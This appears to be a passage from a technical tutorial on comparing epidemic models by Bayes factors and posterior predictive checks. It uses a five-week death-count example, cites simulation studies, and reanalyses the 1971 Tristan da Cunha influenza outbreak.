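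Another reason BIC differs from the exact evidence is that its formula keeps only the terms that grow with the number of data points, which leaves out the width of the prior. Its penalty is about the same as that from a prior for c with a standard deviation of 0.12, much narrower than the 0.5 in the example. With that narrower prior, the exact evidence is a tie. No normal prior centred on zero could give odds above 1.2 to 1 for the curve, yet BIC implies 1.3 to 1. BIC is a poor approximation here because there are only five data points.

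### How the criteria perform in tests

Pooley and Marion (2018), in *Bayesian model evidence as a practical alternative to deviance information criterion*, simulated one epidemic from each of four models: SI (in which nobody recovers), SEI, SIR and SEIR. Each simulated population had 50 people, and the data were periodic test results that missed 20% of infections and wrongly flagged 5% of uninfected people. They scored all four models on every data set, using steppingstone sampling to estimate the evidence, which was highest for the true model in all four cases. DIC has no single definition when some events are unobserved, so they tried four versions, and each chose a wrong model at least once.

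The evidence took about as long to calculate as DIC, even though it needed 50 MCMC chains instead of one. With more chains, neighbouring temperatures are closer together and each chain needs fewer samples for the same accuracy. Pooley and Marion expected this advantage to disappear for very large models.

Four data sets are few, and Pooley and Marion conceded that the test was not entirely fair to DIC, which is meant for prediction and not for finding the true model. The evidence was also imperfect in their other tests. In a model of an inherited trait with five real influences, it was highest for the version with four, though not by enough to rule out five or six. DIC also did poorly when Alharthi and colleagues compared two distributions for the infectious period. With wide priors, it chose the same distribution whichever of the two had generated the data.

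Neuroimaging researchers have tested AIC and BIC against the free energy on simulated activity in three connected brain regions. They compared two models that differed by one connection, using data generated from the larger model. The free energy identified the larger model, but AIC and BIC failed to, even when there was little noise. The smaller model could mimic the effect of the missing connection by making another one about five times as strong. The prior made such a strength very unlikely, but AIC and BIC don't depend on how plausible a parameter's value is. The simulation drew the strengths of the connections it varied from the same priors that the free energy used, so the priors were helpful by design. In a real analysis, a badly chosen prior could make the free energy favor the wrong model.

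### Checking an estimate

A forecaster should calculate the evidence by two methods that are likely to fail in different ways. *Approximating multivariate posterior distribution functions from Monte Carlo samples* (2017) compares seven estimates of the log evidence for data on lynx and hare numbers. For the lynx, thermodynamic integration, nested sampling and a third dedicated method gave values between 0.5 and 0.8. Two estimates made by fitting a smooth surface to the posterior sample were 4.6 and 5.2, close to each other but both far too high. Agreement between similar methods is therefore weak support for an estimate. Thermodynamic integration and importance sampling are a better pair. However, both can miss a second peak in the posterior, so the MCMC runs should start from widely separated parameter values.

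The next check is to repeat each calculation several times. If two models' log evidences each have a standard error of 1.9, as power posteriors did in Touloupou and colleagues' test, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.7. A log Bayes factor of 3, or odds of 20 to 1, would be barely more than one standard error from zero. Some of the repeats should use more temperatures or live points, because a run with too few can give the same wrong answer every time.

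The program should also reproduce a known answer. Pooley and Marion checked their steppingstone program against an exact formula for a model with ten normally distributed parameters. The five-week example is a smaller test, with a log Bayes factor of −1.16. For epidemics, Alharthi and colleagues derived exact Bayes factors for outbreaks in which every infection and recovery time is known, so a forecaster can simulate such an outbreak and compare the results. The forecaster can also simulate data from each candidate model, with as many observations as the real record has, and count how often the program gives the highest evidence to the model that produced them. If it often chooses another model despite passing the first three checks, the data are probably too few to separate the candidates.

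## Reading a Bayes factor

In the five-week example, the Bayes factor for the curve is 0.31. A health ministry would rather know how probable each model is, which also depends on how plausible the models were before the counts arrived. For K models, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(M_k \mid Y) = \frac{P(Y \mid M_k)\,P(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(Y \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}.$$

If the line and the curve start out equally plausible, the curve's probability is 0.31/1.31, or 24%. A forecaster who knows that epidemics rarely grow steadily for long might start at 3 to 1 in favour of the curve and would end at 48%.

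The probabilities of the listed models add up to one, so they depend on which models are listed. Three versions of the straight line, which differ only in what they assume about the effect of restrictions, have the same evidence. If the forecaster lists all three beside the curve and gives each model a prior probability of 25%, the curve's probability falls from 24% to 9%, although the counts are the same. Giving the three lines a combined prior probability of 50% restores the 24%. It is therefore safer to divide the prior probability among model families first, and then within each family.

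### Jeffreys's scale

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, sorted Bayes factors into bands. The table uses Chatha and colleagues' labels for these bands. The last column assumes that the two models were equally plausible before seeing the data.

| Bayes factor | Label | Natural logarithm | Probability of the favoured model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | negligible | 0 to 1.15 | 50% to 76% |
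| 3.2 to 10 | substantial | 1.15 to 2.30 | 76% to 91% |
| 10 to 32 | strong | 2.30 to 3.45 | 91% to 97% |
| 32 to 100 | very strong | 3.45 to 4.61 | 97% to 99% |
| over 100 | decisive | over 4.61 | over 99% |

Jeffreys set the boundaries between his categories at half-powers of ten for convenience. The Bayes factor for the straight line is 3.19, slightly above the first boundary of 3.16, so the support for the line is "substantial". If the prior standard deviation for c were 0.49 instead of 0.5, the Bayes factor would be 3.13 and the support would be "negligible".

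The labels also don't include the starting odds. A Bayes factor of 10 is "strong", but if the odds were 20 to 1 against a model, they are still 2 to 1 against it afterwards. The labels don't reflect the consequences of a mistake either. A ministry may want to prepare for full hospitals even if the model that predicts them has only a 10% probability. The labels are also only reliable if the evidence is accurate, and the error in computing it can be wider than two of the bands.

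### The width of the prior

The five counts did not require a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for c, but the forecaster can judge whether it is reasonable by working out what it implies about growth. The logarithm of weekly growth changes by 2c each week, so an outbreak that grows by 49% one week shrinks by 45% the next if c = −0.5 and quadruples if c = 0.5. Swings this large are ordinary under the prior. If c is −0.1 or 0.1, growth of 49% becomes 22% or 82% the next week, which is much closer to how outbreaks usually behave.

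| Prior standard deviation of c | Bayes factor for the curve | Probability of the curve, from equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.016 | 1.6% |

Narrowing the prior from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the Bayes factor from 0.31 to 1.10, so the line is no longer preferred. The forecast changes less. The curve's 95% interval for week 9 shifts from 1–1,600 deaths to 3–1,900, and its central value from 42 to 74.

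In the other direction, the Bayes factor falls without limit. When the prior standard deviation Σ is much larger than the standard error σ of the estimate,

$$B \approx \frac{\sigma}{\Sigma}\,e^{z^2/2},$$

where z is the distance of the estimate from zero in standard errors. Making the prior ten times as wide makes the Bayes factor ten times smaller, whatever the data. This is the Lindley–Bartlett effect, after the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Maurice Bartlett, who both wrote about it in 1957.

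Suppose the estimated bend had been −0.16, three standard errors from zero. A conventional significance test would reject the straight line with a p-value of about 0.003. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the Bayes factor would also favour the curve, by 9 to 1. With a standard deviation of 5, the two models would be about equal, and with 50, the Bayes factor would favour the line by more than 10 to 1. A forecaster who makes the prior very wide to be neutral therefore favours the straight line, because nearly all of that prior covers bends that no outbreak could have.

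A prior can also be too narrow. Alharthi and colleagues simulated an outbreak in which 22 of 30 people caught the disease and infectious times varied little around an average of 1. They compared the model that had generated the data with one in which infectious times vary widely. With exponential priors of mean 1 on every rate, the Bayes factor favoured the wrong model by about 2 million to 1 (a log Bayes factor of 14.5). With prior means of 10 the models tied, and with means of 100 the Bayes factor favoured the true model by 2.4 to 1.

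The same prior on the rate implied different priors on the average infectious time in the two models. This time was one divided by the rate in the wrong model and ten divided by the rate in the true one, so the prior with mean 1 gave a time above 10 a probability of 10% in the wrong model and 63% in the true one. Putting the same prior on the average infectious time in both models would have avoided the problem. Wide priors did little harm here because each model had one such rate, so the penalties for width largely cancelled. They don't cancel when only one model has the parameter, as with c.

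### How often scarce data settle the question

Chatha and colleagues measured how often a Bayes factor identifies the right model when data are scarce. They simulated epidemics in a population of 100 people in five age groups, using two SIR models. One used the same infection rate for everyone, and the other used a separate rate for each age group. The data were only the final number infected in each group. The team generated 1,000 data sets from each model, estimated the evidence with their neural method, and counted a model as chosen when the Bayes factor in its favor was above 3.2.

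| Transmission in the simulated data | Chose the single rate | Chose five rates | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 53% | 6% | 41% |
| Varying by age | 10% | 65% | 25% |

If the two situations are equally common, the Bayes factor is inconclusive in a third of outbreaks. When it passes the threshold in favor of the single rate, it is right 84% of the time, compared with 91% when it favors the five rates. With about twenty people in each group, chance alone can make one group look more susceptible than another, and an outbreak that dies out early provides almost no evidence about either model.

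More detailed data don't always help identify the right model. Alharthi and colleagues also simulated outbreaks in which they knew every infection and recovery time. They compared the ordinary SIR model with one in which new infections rise with the square root of the number of infectious people. In populations of 50, the Bayes factor favoured the SIR model in only 48% of the outbreaks simulated from it. Increasing the population to 200 raised this to 72%, and doubling the infection rate as well raised it to 92%. The two models differ most when many people are infectious at once, so they are easiest to tell apart in large, fast epidemics.

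Scarce data also limit how strongly a Bayes factor can favour a simpler model. In the five-week example, the Bayes factor for the line is highest when the estimated bend is exactly zero, and even then it is only 9.4 with a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and 2.1 with 0.1. With the narrower prior, no set of five counts could give the line "substantial" support, whereas a sharp enough bend could favour the curve by any amount.

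The same imbalance appears in larger models. Adeoye, Didelot and Spencer (2025), in *Bayesian Spatio-Temporal Modelling for Infectious Disease Outbreak Detection*, simulated five years of monthly cases in nine cities from eight models, seven of which included local outbreaks, and scored all eight on each data set. The true model always had the highest evidence. When the data contained outbreaks, the model without them was at least 84 log units behind the true one. When there were no outbreaks, the next-best model was only 0.1 log units behind, or odds of 1.1 to 1, because a model with outbreaks behaves much like the simpler one if its outbreaks are very rare or very weak.

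### When every candidate is wrong

In all these simulations, one of the candidates was the true model. No compartment model describes a real epidemic exactly, and when none of the candidates is true, Bayes factors can greatly overstate the evidence for one model over another.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate this with a fair coin and two wrong models. One model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6, so they are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 30, and 1.5 to the power of 30 is about 190,000. In 73% of such data sets, one of the models has a posterior probability above 99%, and chance determines which one. After 100,000 tosses, the figure is 97%. More data therefore make strong support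 for one model more common, even though neither model is better.

If one model is slightly better, Bayesian model comparison will favor it given enough data. But when Yang and Zhu changed the first model's probability of heads to 0.42, closer to the truth, the worse model still had a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets with 1,000 tosses. They concluded that the method may become overconfident before it becomes reliable, and suggested that this helps explain why biologists often find near-certain support for conflicting evolutionary trees.

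The same problem occurs with real data. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the American economy, in which one version had a probability of 0.99. They made 1,000 similar data sets by resampling blocks of the original series. Only 35% of these data sets gave any version a probability above 0.99, and five different versions passed that level in at least one data set.

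For linear regression, Oelrich and colleagues also derived how much the log Bayes factor varies between data sets from the same source. It varies more when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the other is not, and when they understate the noise. This is a problem for epidemic forecasters, because a good list of candidate models includes models with different mechanisms, and these are the most prone to overconfidence.

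Understated noise is easier to correct. With the prior standard deviation of 0.5 in the five-week example, if the straight line is right but the noise is 0.4 instead of the assumed 0.2, the chance that the Bayes factor wrongly favours the curve by a factor of more than 3.2 rises from 1% to 19%.

Treating correlated observations as independent has a similar effect. Suppose the forecaster replaces each weekly count with seven daily counts and treats them as independent readings of that week's level, even though a single reporting error shifts all seven. The estimate of c stays at −0.079, but its standard error falls from 0.053 to 0.020. The Bayes factor for the curve rises from 0.31 to about 84, or "very strong" support, without any new information. Fitting running totals as if their errors were independent also overstates how much information the data contain.

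If the noise model is wrong, the evidence can fail to prevent overfitting. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted regressions that assumed constant noise to data whose noise varied from point to point. As the data grew, the posterior shifted to worse models with more and more parameters. Before interpreting any Bayes factor, a forecaster should therefore choose a noise model that allows for extra scatter and correlation between neighbouring counts.

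### The dispute over priors

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, and others object to Bayes factors because they depend on features of the prior that are often arbitrary and otherwise have almost no effect. The five-week example supports this objection. Widening the prior standard deviation of c from 0.5 to 10 barely changes the forecast but divides the Bayes factor by about twenty. The data make up for a careless prior when the forecaster estimates c, but not when comparing models. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* lists this sensitivity among the disadvantages of model probabilities and proposes a different way to weight models.

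Gelman's alternative depends on the kind of comparison. In a blog post that shares its title with Oelrich and colleagues' work, *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), he is usually content with ordinary Bayesian estimation for continuous parameters. For separate models, he finds that weights based on predictive performance seem to work much better than model probabilities. In the five-week example, a forecaster who follows this advice would keep c with a sensible prior rather than choose between the line and the curve. That is harder when the candidates have different mechanisms. Gelman also concedes a gap in the theory, since one can often embed separate models in a continuous family or divide a continuous family into separate models.

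Defenders of evidence reply that a prior is part of the model, so a curve that allows an outbreak to quadruple the week after it grew by 49% should score worse than one that rules this out. MacKay used evidence to compare priors as well as equations. Forecasters can also test a prior before using it by simulating data from it.

The reply is convincing for c, because people know roughly how quickly epidemics speed up and slow down, which rules out a standard deviation of 10. It is weaker for parameters nobody knows much about, such as the effect of an untried restriction, where several widths may pass every check and still give different Bayes factors. Some conclusions still hold for all these widths. For example, the five counts don't support adding c, because no width gives the curve odds above 1.22 to 1. But how strongly they support leaving it out depends on the width.

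### What to report

A single Bayes factor does not show how much the result depends on the prior, so a forecaster should publish a table of Bayes factors across the priors that a reasonable expert might defend. Alharthi and colleagues made such a table for a measles outbreak that infected all 188 susceptible children in the German village of Hagelloch in 1861. They started from a model with several routes of infection and removed one route at a time. The table gives the log Bayes factor for keeping each route, for three prior means of the infection rates.

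| Route of infection | Prior mean 0.1 | Prior mean 1 | Prior mean 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First school classroom | 71.0 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| Second school classroom | 12.7 | 12.8 | 20.9 |
| Household | 1.7 | 18.1 | −8.2 |

Infection in the classrooms has decisive support under every prior. For infection within households, the odds range from 69 million to 1 in favour to almost 4,000 to 1 against. Someone who saw only the middle column would be sure that measles spread within households, although the last column strongly favours the opposite conclusion. The table should also show the effect of other doubtful assumptions. When Alharthi and colleagues fixed the infectious period before symptoms at one day instead of estimating it, the results favoured household infection under all three priors.

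The forecaster should also publish the recovery rate, which is how often the comparison picks the right model on simulated data. Adeoye and colleagues simulated one data set per model, which shows that the method can work but not how often it does. In the five-week example, the rates can be calculated exactly. The next table gives them, with a Bayes factor above 3.2 counted as a choice and the curve's bend drawn from its prior.

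| Prior standard deviation of c | Weeks of data | True model | Chooses the line | Chooses the curve | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | line | 86% | 1% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 5 | curve | 13% | 78% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 5 | line | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 5 | curve | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 8 | line | 78% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 8 | curve | 15% | 70% | 15% |

The high rates in the first two rows are misleading, because the wider prior mostly generates extreme bends that are easy to recognise. With realistic bends, five weeks of counts almost never identify the line, and identify the curve less than a third of the time. Three more weeks would bring the rates to 78% and 70%, so the ministry would gain more from waiting for those counts than from calculating the evidence more precisely now.

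## Posterior predictive checks, and what they miss

Model evidence only ranks the models on a forecaster's list, so the top-ranked model may still fit badly. Suppose the five weekly death counts had been 23, 27, 117, 59 and 115. The Bayes factor for the curve depends only on the estimated bend, so it would be 0.33, close to the 0.31 from the original counts. Yet neither model could plausibly have produced these counts. For week 3, the best-fitting line gives 55 deaths and the best-fitting curve 64, not 117. With noise of about 20%, the chance of misses as large as these across the five weeks is about 1 in 5,000 under either model.

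### How a check works

A posterior predictive check tests one model on its own by comparing the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model:

1. Choose a feature T of the data, such as the day of the peak.
2. Draw a set of parameter values from the posterior.
3. Simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, including the noise.
4. Calculate T for the simulated data.
5. Repeat some thousands of times and count how often the simulated T is at least as large as the observed one.

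This share is the posterior predictive p-value:

$$p = P\big(T(Y_{\text{rep}}) \ge T(Y) \mid Y\big),$$

where $Y_{\text{rep}}$ is a simulated data set. A value close to 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces the observed feature. It is not the probability that the model is true. The check costs little, because the forecaster needs the posterior draws for the forecast anyway.

The result of a check depends heavily on which feature is checked. The table shows checks of the straight line against the original counts of 21, 40, 64, 88 and 104. Its last column gives the share of simulated data sets in which the feature is at least as low as the observed value.

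| Feature | Observed | Middle of the simulations | Share as low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of deaths | 55 | 55 | 50% |
| Average weekly growth | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Deaths in week 5 | 104 | 122 | 27% |
| Growth from week 4 to week 5 | 18% | 49% | 21% |
| Bend | −0.079 | 0 | 7% |

The line passes the first two checks perfectly, but it would pass them with any counts, because its parameters a and b adjust to match those features. The bend is the most informative feature because the line has no parameter that can adjust to it. The bend also matters most for the forecast, since it determines whether deaths are still rising in week 9.

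### Choosing features for the forecast

Gibson, Streftaris and Thong (2018), in *Comparison and Assessment of Epidemic Models*, reviewed how epidemic modellers criticise their models. They follow the statistician George Box, who advised modellers to "worry selectively" about a model's faults. If a model will be used to forecast future cases, it is sensible to check the curve of infections over time. If it will be used to decide which farms to cull, the curve matters less than whether the model predicts the right farms. After the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Britain, modellers therefore measured the share of farms whose status their simulations predicted correctly. A hospital planner might check the height and date of the peak and the speed of the decline after it.

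A few summary numbers leave out most of the information in a complex data set, so a model can match all of them and still be wrong in other ways. Gibson and colleagues also describe checks on events that nobody observed. In one version, each individual becomes infected when its total exposure reaches its own threshold. The standard model implies that these thresholds follow an exponential distribution. The fitting program fills in the missing infection times, calculates the thresholds they imply and tests whether those thresholds follow that distribution. In a study of a fungus spreading among radish plants, this test revealed a poor fit, which the researchers attributed to differences between repeated experiments.

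The method is weak where the observations contain little information about the missing events, because the program uses the model to fill them in and the filled-in events then agree with the model. Ordinary checks also can't test non-identifiable parameters. For example, the versions of the straight line with different assumptions about the effect of restrictions simulate identical data for the first five weeks, so every check on those weeks gives them the same result, although their forecasts for week 9 differ widely.

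Checks also barely depend on the width of the prior, because it affects them only through the posterior. This helps when nobody knows what prior to use, but it means that a check does not penalise a model for its flexibility.

### Why the checks are lenient

An ordinary check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, give an extreme example. They fitted a normal distribution to data from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very large outliers, and used the average as the feature to check. As the data grow, the fitted mean moves closer to the observed average, so the p-value tends to 0.5 whether or not the data are normal.

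In the five-week example, the forecaster checks the 104 deaths in week 5 against a line that was partly fitted to them. The line fitted to all five weeks gives 122 deaths for week 5, and 27% of simulated counts are 104 or lower. A line fitted only to weeks 1 to 4 gives 154, and 11% of simulated counts are that low.

A p-value is calibrated if a correct model gets a value below 5% in 5% of data sets, below 10% in 10%, and so on. But the p-values of ordinary checks usually cluster around one half, so a value of 20% may be more surprising than it looks. The next table gives the chance that each check of the straight line produces a p-value below 5%. The last column assumes a true bend of −0.1, which would reduce weekly growth of 49% to 22% a week later.

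| Feature | Weeks used for fitting | If the line is right | If the true bend is −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 1 to 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Deaths in week 5 | 1 to 5 | 0.05% | 4% |
| Deaths in week 5 | 1 to 4 | 5% | 47% |
| Bend | 1 to 5 | 5% | 59% |

Holding back week 5 makes the check far more likely to detect the bend, but testing the bend directly works better and needs no held-out data. Moran and colleagues explain that using the same data to fit and check a model does no harm if the feature being checked is independent of the estimated parameters. This independence is easy to verify for a straight line but often difficult for a compartment model, where most parameters affect the whole curve.

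Using the same data to fit and check a model matters most when the model overfits, because it then matches those data closely. Moran and colleagues fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 data points. The model overfitted when the prior on the coefficients was wide but not when it was narrow. The ordinary check still gave the overfitted model p-values of about 0.5. Two published corrections, which compare the p-value with those from simulated data sets, didn't help. They correct the rate of false alarms, but rescaling a p-value can't add information about overfitting that it lacks. A check on held-out data did reject the overfitted model.

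### Checking against held-out data

In *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022), Li and Huggins independently proposed the same remedy as Moran and colleagues, which is to fit the model to part of the data and calculate the p-value on the rest. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) divides a check into three parts: a distribution that generates simulated data, a function that measures the feature, and a real data set for comparison. A held-out check compares the simulations with new data, which calibrates the p-value under standard conditions.

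Splitting also leaves less data for fitting the model and less for testing it. For small data sets, Li and Huggins recommend using 50% to 70% of the data for fitting. They advise against the method when the prior supplies a tenth or more of the total information. In their simulations of this case, which placed the true value far out in the prior's tail, the check rejected correct models too often. Early in an epidemic, priors from medical studies often supply much more information than that, so a failed check may only mean that the prior was inaccurate.

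With a time series, the forecaster also has to choose between holding back a few points from every stretch, so that the model only has to fill gaps, and holding back the end, so that it has to extrapolate. Li and Huggins compared the two on the delays of 327,346 flights that left New York City in 2013, using a model based on the month, the weekday and the distance. The ordinary check gave a p-value of 0.13 and the gap-filling check 0.63, but the extrapolation check gave a value below 0.001. They also tested an elaborate model of 20 years of daily births in the United States, with seasonal, weekday and holiday effects. It passed many of the checks on replication and gap-filling but failed almost every check on extrapolation. A forecaster who needs to look more than a short way ahead should therefore hold back the end of the series.

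Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, discuss methods that waste less data. Leave-one-out checks predict each observation from all the others and record the share of the predictive distribution that lies below the actual value. For a good model, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The shares are not independent, because any two fits share almost all their data, so standard tests of evenness detect problems less often than they should. Tesso and Vehtari devised tests that account for this dependence. However, leaving out one day in the middle of an epidemic still tests how well the model fills a gap, because the neighbouring days nearly determine the missing one.

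Sequential checks predict each observation only from earlier ones. For the straight line, 36% of the forecast distribution lay below the actual count in week 3, 23% in week 4 and 11% in week 5. Each count was below the middle of its forecast, by a growing margin, as expected if growth were slowing. But all three shares would fall below 50% by chance one time in eight, so this suggests the straight line may be wrong but isn't enough to reject it.

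### Predictive error and the wrong mechanism

Some modellers also use predictive checks to choose between models, picking the one whose simulated data are closest to the observed data. Chatha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 epidemics simulated from an SIR model in a closed population of 100 people. The data were the share of people who had shown symptoms by each of ten time points. The team compared the SIR model with four rivals, calculating the evidence with their neural method and measuring predictive error as the average squared distance between simulated and observed data.

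| Model | How it differs from SIR | Squared predictive error | Rejected by misfit test at 5% | Bayes factor for SIR over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | true model | 0.163 | 3.6% | |
| Constant risk | risk does not depend on how many are infectious | 0.085 | 42.0% | decisive in 40–50% of trials |
| SI | nobody recovers | 0.128 | 41.9% | decisive in 40–50% of trials |
| SIRS | immunity wears off | 0.120 | 3.7% | mostly negligible |
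| SEIR | adds an exposed stage | 0.912 | 35.1% | decisive in 40–50% of trials |

Choosing the model with the lowest predictive error would have picked the constant-risk model in 90% of trials, the SI model in 10%, and the true model in none. (The article gives the number of epidemics behind these percentages as 20 in one place and 1,000 in another.) Picking the constant-risk model by mistake would matter in practice, because under that model isolating infectious people does not protect anyone else.

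The reason lies in how squared error treats uncertainty. For a model with predictive mean m and variance v, the error against an observation x is

$$\big\langle (x_{\text{rep}} - x)^2 \big\rangle = (m - x)^2 + v,$$

so every bit of spread in the predictions counts against the model. If real outcomes have variance v, a model that predicts exactly the right distribution has an expected error of 2v on new data. A model that predicts the right mean with no spread at all has an error of only v. The measure therefore rewards overconfidence. In the constant-risk model, people catch the disease independently of one another, so at a given infection rate the standard deviation of the total is never more than about 5 people. In an SIR epidemic of this size, luck in the first few infections can decide whether there is an outbreak at all, and the true model pays for predicting this.

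A proper check would test whether the observed data look typical of a model's simulations, not which model comes closest. The misfit test in the table does this by comparing evidence. Its p-value is the share of data sets simulated from the model's prior that have lower evidence than the observed one. The test rarely rejected the true model, but it also failed to reject each wrong model in more than half of the trials.

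Bayes factors did somewhat better, in that they never depended on predictive spread alone, but they were decisive against three of the rivals in fewer than half of the trials. Much of this weakness comes from the data. The priors put the infection rate below the recovery rate in half of all draws, so many simulated epidemics probably died out after a few cases and contained almost no information about transmission. SIRS is nearly impossible to reject because it behaves like SIR when immunity wears off very slowly. In the same article's comparison of one infection rate with five age-specific rates, predictive error also barely distinguished the two models when the simpler one was true.

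A check can also miss a problem because the feature it compares hides it. Adeoye and colleagues fitted their model without local outbreaks to simulated data that contained them. The model's log evidence was 84 to 562 units below the true model's, yet its 95% predictive intervals for total cases nearly always contained the actual totals. Adding up nine cities hides outbreaks in individual cities, and the model's flexible time trend can absorb much of what is left. On real meningococcal disease data from 28 European countries, the same check flagged one month out of 84, January 2018, when the model without outbreaks predicted too few cases. Calibrated 95% intervals would miss about four months in 84 by chance, so even this result suggests the test is lenient.

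### Influenza on Tristan da Cunha, 1971

On 13 August 1971, a ship from Cape Town landed five islanders on Tristan da Cunha, a remote British island in the South Atlantic. All five had respiratory symptoms during the voyage or just after it. Influenza spread through the island's only village within days. Three weeks later, as cases were falling, a second wave began. The outbreak lasted 59 days. Of the 284 islanders, 273 fell ill, 92 of them twice. The records include the exact day of 312 of the 365 attacks.

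Camacho, Ballesteros and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining rapid reinfections in multiple-wave influenza outbreaks*, turned six explanations for the second attacks into compartment models:

- Two viruses: two viruses that spread at different speeds arrived together.
- Mutation: the virus changed during the first wave, and immunity to the old form protected only partly against the new one.
- All-or-nothing immunity: some people gained no lasting immunity and could catch the same virus again.
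- Partial immunity: everyone gained some immunity, but it only reduced the risk of reinfection.
- Relapse: some people never cleared the virus and fell ill again without a new exposure.
- Window of reinfection: lasting immunity took time to develop, which left people briefly unprotected after they recovered.

All six models are stochastic, because in a village of 284 people an epidemic can easily die out by chance between two waves. *A Biological Model for Influenza Transmission* (2007) fitted a deterministic model similar to the all-or-nothing one to the same outbreak and estimated an R₀ of 6.4, compared with 11.3 in the stochastic version. Camacho and colleagues attributed most of the gap to chance extinction, which a deterministic model cannot represent.

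Ranking the models by AIC, corrected for small samples, put the window model first and the all-or-nothing model within 2 points of it. The two-virus and mutation models were more than 7 points behind, and the partial immunity and relapse models were about 10 or more behind. By a common rule of thumb, a model within 2 points of the best has substantial support, and one 10 points behind has essentially none.

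Camacho and colleagues then simulated 100,000 outbreaks from each best-fitting model. These were plug-in simulations, without parameter uncertainty, but whether the epidemic survives the gap between the waves was an excellent feature to check. In the mutation model, the new variant starts in a single person and has a 60% chance of dying out early. In the two-virus model, the slower virus has a 35% chance of disappearing during the first wave. In the partial-immunity model, reinfection has to be common enough to carry the epidemic through the gap but rare enough for it to end after two waves. The window and all-or-nothing models rarely died out in the gap. The relapse model never did, since relapses need no contact between people, but the shape of its epidemic curve fitted poorly.

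### The 2026 reanalysis

Chatha and colleagues refitted the six models by Bayesian methods and added a standard SEIR model, in which nobody can be infected twice, as a baseline. The table shows their results beside the 2011 ranking. The squared errors come from posterior predictive simulations, and the p-values come from the misfit test.

| Model | Gap in corrected AIC (2011) | Error, all 59 days | Error, second wave | Misfit p-value | Rank by evidence |
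|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | over 7 | 0.0266 | 0.0268 | 0.335 | 1 |
| Window of reinfection | 0 | 0.0255 | 0.0267 | 0.443 | 2 |
| All-or-nothing | up to 2 | 0.0244 | 0.0257 | 0.245 | 3 |
| Two viruses | over 7 | 0.0244 | 0.0256 | 0.160 | 4 or 5 |
| Partial immunity | about 10 or more | 0.0276 | 0.0324 | 0.360 | 4 or 5 |
| SEIR baseline | not included | 0.0336 | 0.0327 | 0.043 | 6 |
| Relapse | about 10 or more | 0.0352 | 0.0357 | 0.013 | 7 |

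In the predictive simulations, the relapse model and the baseline both put the first peak around day 12, several days late. The other five models had similar errors over the whole outbreak, but on the second wave alone the partial immunity model did hardly better than the baseline. The remaining four were too close to separate by predictive error. They could be ranked clearly only by their evidence, which was substantially higher for the mutation and window models than for the all-or-nothing model.

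The misfit test did not reject any model at the 5% level after the team adjusted the p-values for running seven tests, which have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm at that level. The adjustment raised the baseline's p-value from 0.043 to 0.149. But the baseline is certainly wrong, because it doesn't allow anyone to fall ill twice, and the individual records include 92 repeat cases. Those records rule it out without a statistical test, but the daily counts can't, because they don't record who fell ill.

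Even with only the daily counts, the test could have used a better feature, the total number of cases. The baseline allows at most 284 infections, but the data contain 312 dated attacks. Suppose every islander caught the virus and the reporting rate was 99%, the highest the prior allowed. With Poisson noise added to each day's new cases, as in the 2011 models, only about 4% of simulated outbreaks would have 312 or more recorded cases. Any lower attack or reporting rate would make that share smaller. The same problem appears in the fitted model, which needed almost complete reporting to get near the observed numbers.

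### Why the rankings disagree

The main disagreement is about the mutation model, which ranked well behind in 2011 but first in 2026. AIC scores each model at its best-fitting parameter values, whereas the evidence averages over the prior. The mutation model can therefore rank higher on evidence than on AIC if it fits reasonably well over a larger share of its prior than the other models do. Chatha and colleagues favour this explanation. They found that the data left the reporting rate and other parameters very uncertain, so the best fit may partly reflect noise.

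Other differences between the analyses could also have changed the ranking. The 2011 team estimated the numbers of infected and immune people at the start, and AIC's penalty counted them as parameters. The 2026 team fixed these numbers at the 2011 estimates, which they also used to help set their priors. Information from the outbreak therefore entered the evidence twice, which may have helped some models more than others.

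The data also differed. Chatha and colleagues scored the models on three-day averages with added noise instead of the daily counts. In the 2011 analysis, the differences between the models came from the gap between the waves, from the second wave and from the final fade-out. Daily counts in the gap and the fade-out were low, so averaging and noise could easily have blurred the details that had counted against the mutation model. Calculating the evidence from the daily counts, with priors on the starting numbers, would show which explanation is right.

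Neither ranking reflects other evidence about influenza. New strains usually take years to escape a population's immunity. To fit the second wave, the mutation had to change the virus within weeks by about as much as global influenza changes in two to eight years. Nobody tested whether the viruses from the two waves differed. A forecaster who thought the mutation ten times less likely than the window model would need a Bayes factor of 10 in its favour to reach even odds.

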